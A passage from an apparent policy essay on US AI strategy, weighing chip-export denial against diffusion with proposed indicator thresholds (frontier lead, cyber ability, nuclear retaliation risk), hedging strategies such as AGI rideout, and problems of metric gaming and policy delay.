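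*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for moving in steps. It models a regulator and an AI company that may care too little about harm to society. Both learn about the technology as its use expands and as time passes, but expansion is irreversible. The regulator's best protection in the worst case is to cap how fast the technology can grow and adjust the cap as evidence arrives, because restraint now preserves the option to halt later.

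A quota on chip exports could work much the same way, rising or falling every few months with the evidence. But the proof does not apply to a contest between states, because an American regulator cannot cap what Chinese companies do.

### Thresholds for five indicators

In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage. Their own views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make the crisis less stable. A government would have less to improvise in such a crisis if it had already chosen its thresholds for changing strategy.

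The table proposes some. Most of the numbers are new judgements, and the last column identifies the parts that come from published sources.

| Indicator | Reading that favours denial | Reading that favours diffusion | Origin of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lead | The leading country's best models, including internal ones, are more than 18 months ahead for two generations in a row | The lead stays below 6 months for two generations, even if progress speeds up | 18 months for two generations: the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, which applied it to closed and open models. The rest: proposed here |
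| Research returns | AI doubles the leader's overall pace, and the leader's efficiency gains exceed its rivals' by a growing margin for a year | Rivals achieve the same speed-up within 6 months | Doubling: Anthropic's safety policy. The rest: proposed here |
| Cyber advantage | A model at OpenAI's "Critical" level repeatedly defeats alert defenders, and nobody matches it or repairs the damage for a year | Rivals match the ability, or defenders repair the flaws, within 6 months | "Critical" level: OpenAI. The rest: proposed here |
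| Threat to nuclear retaliation | A state finds 90% of a capable opponent's hidden launchers or submarines within a day, in war or a realistic exercise | More than 10% are still hidden after a week of searching by a superior force | The need to undermine retaliation: Katzke and Futerman. All numbers: proposed here |
| Commoditization | No independent rival offers a new hacking or research ability within 12 months, at any price | At least three independent companies offer it within 6 months, at a tenth of the original price | Proposed here |

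Each indicator has two thresholds with a gap between them. If a reading falls in the gap, a government would keep its existing policy, which prevents it from reversing course every time a company releases a model. The gap also allows for measurement error.

The nuclear threshold is deliberately set below the capability needed for a disarming strike. Destroying 90% of 100 launchers would leave ten, enough for terrible retaliation. But a nuclear power needs years to build new submarines or decoys, so a warning that came only when a rival could destroy 99.9% would come too late. If the rival has this ability, protecting the nuclear forces matters more than withholding chips.

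Only the nuclear indicator should justify costly or irreversible measures on its own. The frontier lead and commoditization partly measure the same thing, so a government shouldn't count them as two independent signs. A doubling of research speed is weak evidence for denial if every leading company achieves it. A reading on the cyber indicator might justify restricting one model, but it is little help in deciding whether to ban chip sales.

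Suppose an 18-month lead lasting two generations has a probability of 0.4 in a superweapon world and 0.05 in a general-purpose technology world. The likelihood ratio is 8, so observing such a lead would raise the probability of a superweapon world from 20% to 67%. Under the decision rule, that is enough to justify denial even if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If strict chip controls raised the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio would be only 2.5. The same lead would then raise the probability from 20% to 38%, which is not enough to justify denial if the mistakes are equally harmful.

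### Strategies that avoid a single bet

Some policies make sense whether advanced AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whichever course it takes. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to deter conflict and keep future options open, not to win the AI race or slow it down.

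The rideout strategy is a direct alternative to threatening a rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that bids for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This works only if rivals recognise a dangerous project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war, and combines it with mutual restraint and assurances.

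Preparing to ride out the transition to AGI works least well against a very fast intelligence explosion. If a rival's AI invents new weapons faster than anyone can develop countermeasures, hardened data centres may only delay defeat. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique from an anonymous blog, makes this objection and adds that the strategy lacks measurable indicators of when the transition has begun. It also questions whether the necessary hardening, spare capacity and new agencies would be cheap. These criticisms are fair, but a country that prepared would probably still be better off than one that didn't, unless preparing greatly slowed its own AI development.

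JPMorganChase describes American policy under Trump as moving towards an "all-weather" approach that allows for several possible futures. Its May 2026 report has a watchlist for each of seven areas: policy, hardware, models, energy, finance, society and the military. The items are mostly open questions. The most useful for choosing between denial and diffusion include:

- whether Chinese companies can make advanced chips in quantity without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that export controls keep from them
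- whether American allies follow when the United States changes its controls
- whether Chinese developers stop publishing their best models
- whether American companies cut the cost of running their models to near Chinese levels
- whether large technology companies cancel or delay data centres

Lithography is probably the most important of these, because chip controls would lose much of their purpose if China could make good chips in large quantities. JPMorgan's researchers expect a Chinese manufacturer to need at least a decade to threaten ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. The watchlists give earlier warning than productivity statistics, but they are written for businesses and don't specify which answer should change which policy. For example, a Chinese developer might stop publishing its models because it wants more revenue or because it has become more confident in its technology.

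Defence against cyberattack is the clearest example of a measure that is useful whether AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. If protecting power stations and hospitals costs 2, and prevents losses of 10 in the first case and 3 in the second, it is worth doing however likely each case is. CNAS (2025) recommends updating the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents with help from AI companies, holding regular exercises, and working even with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents. Jackson wants resilience and risk management to be core parts of national AI strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret steps" after comparing six strategies.

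Measures that make sense whether AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology, such as installing better software in hospitals, are a good place to start. But they leave the hardest choices open, including whether to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### Gaming, disputes and delay

Once a government ties policy to a number, people have a reason to manipulate it. If the United States promised to relax its chip controls whenever Chinese models were less than six months behind American ones, Chinese developers could train their models for the tests used to measure the gap, making it look smaller than it was. An American chip maker would gain from evidence that AI is a commodity, while an AI company that wanted protection from Chinese rivals would gain from evidence that it isn't. Keeping the tests private makes cheating harder, but other governments and the public then have to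 trust whoever runs them.

Even honest experts can disagree about what the evidence shows. Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag fall on both sides of a six-month threshold, and analyses of the acceleration at Anthropic differ too much to settle whether the pace has doubled. A government could reduce such disputes by choosing the tests, and who will interpret them, before anyone knows the results, but officials who dislike a result could still blame it on the controls or on a single unusual model.

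Delay may be the most serious objection. If a lead grows by half a month every month and a new policy takes a year to have an effect, a government that wants to act before the lead reaches 18 months has to decide when it reaches 12. If the policy takes two years, the government has to decide at six months. By CAISI's estimates, the American lead over China had already reached six months in 2026, without other clear signs that it was growing. The earlier a government sets its trigger, the more often it will react to a false alarm.

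Officials have less time to respond to advances in AI hacking. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. A rule that officials draft in response to one model may take effect after much better models are available.

Officials could save time by preparing the legal powers and budgets in advance. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan for each of their eight worlds that the government could carry out immediately. The government could also make some responses automatic, such as a 90-day pause in new chip licences when a reading crosses its threshold. An automatic response is quick but easy to game, so it works best for measures that officials can readily reverse. Publishing a frontier model's weights or sabotaging a rival's data centre should require a separate decision by people who have examined what caused the reading.
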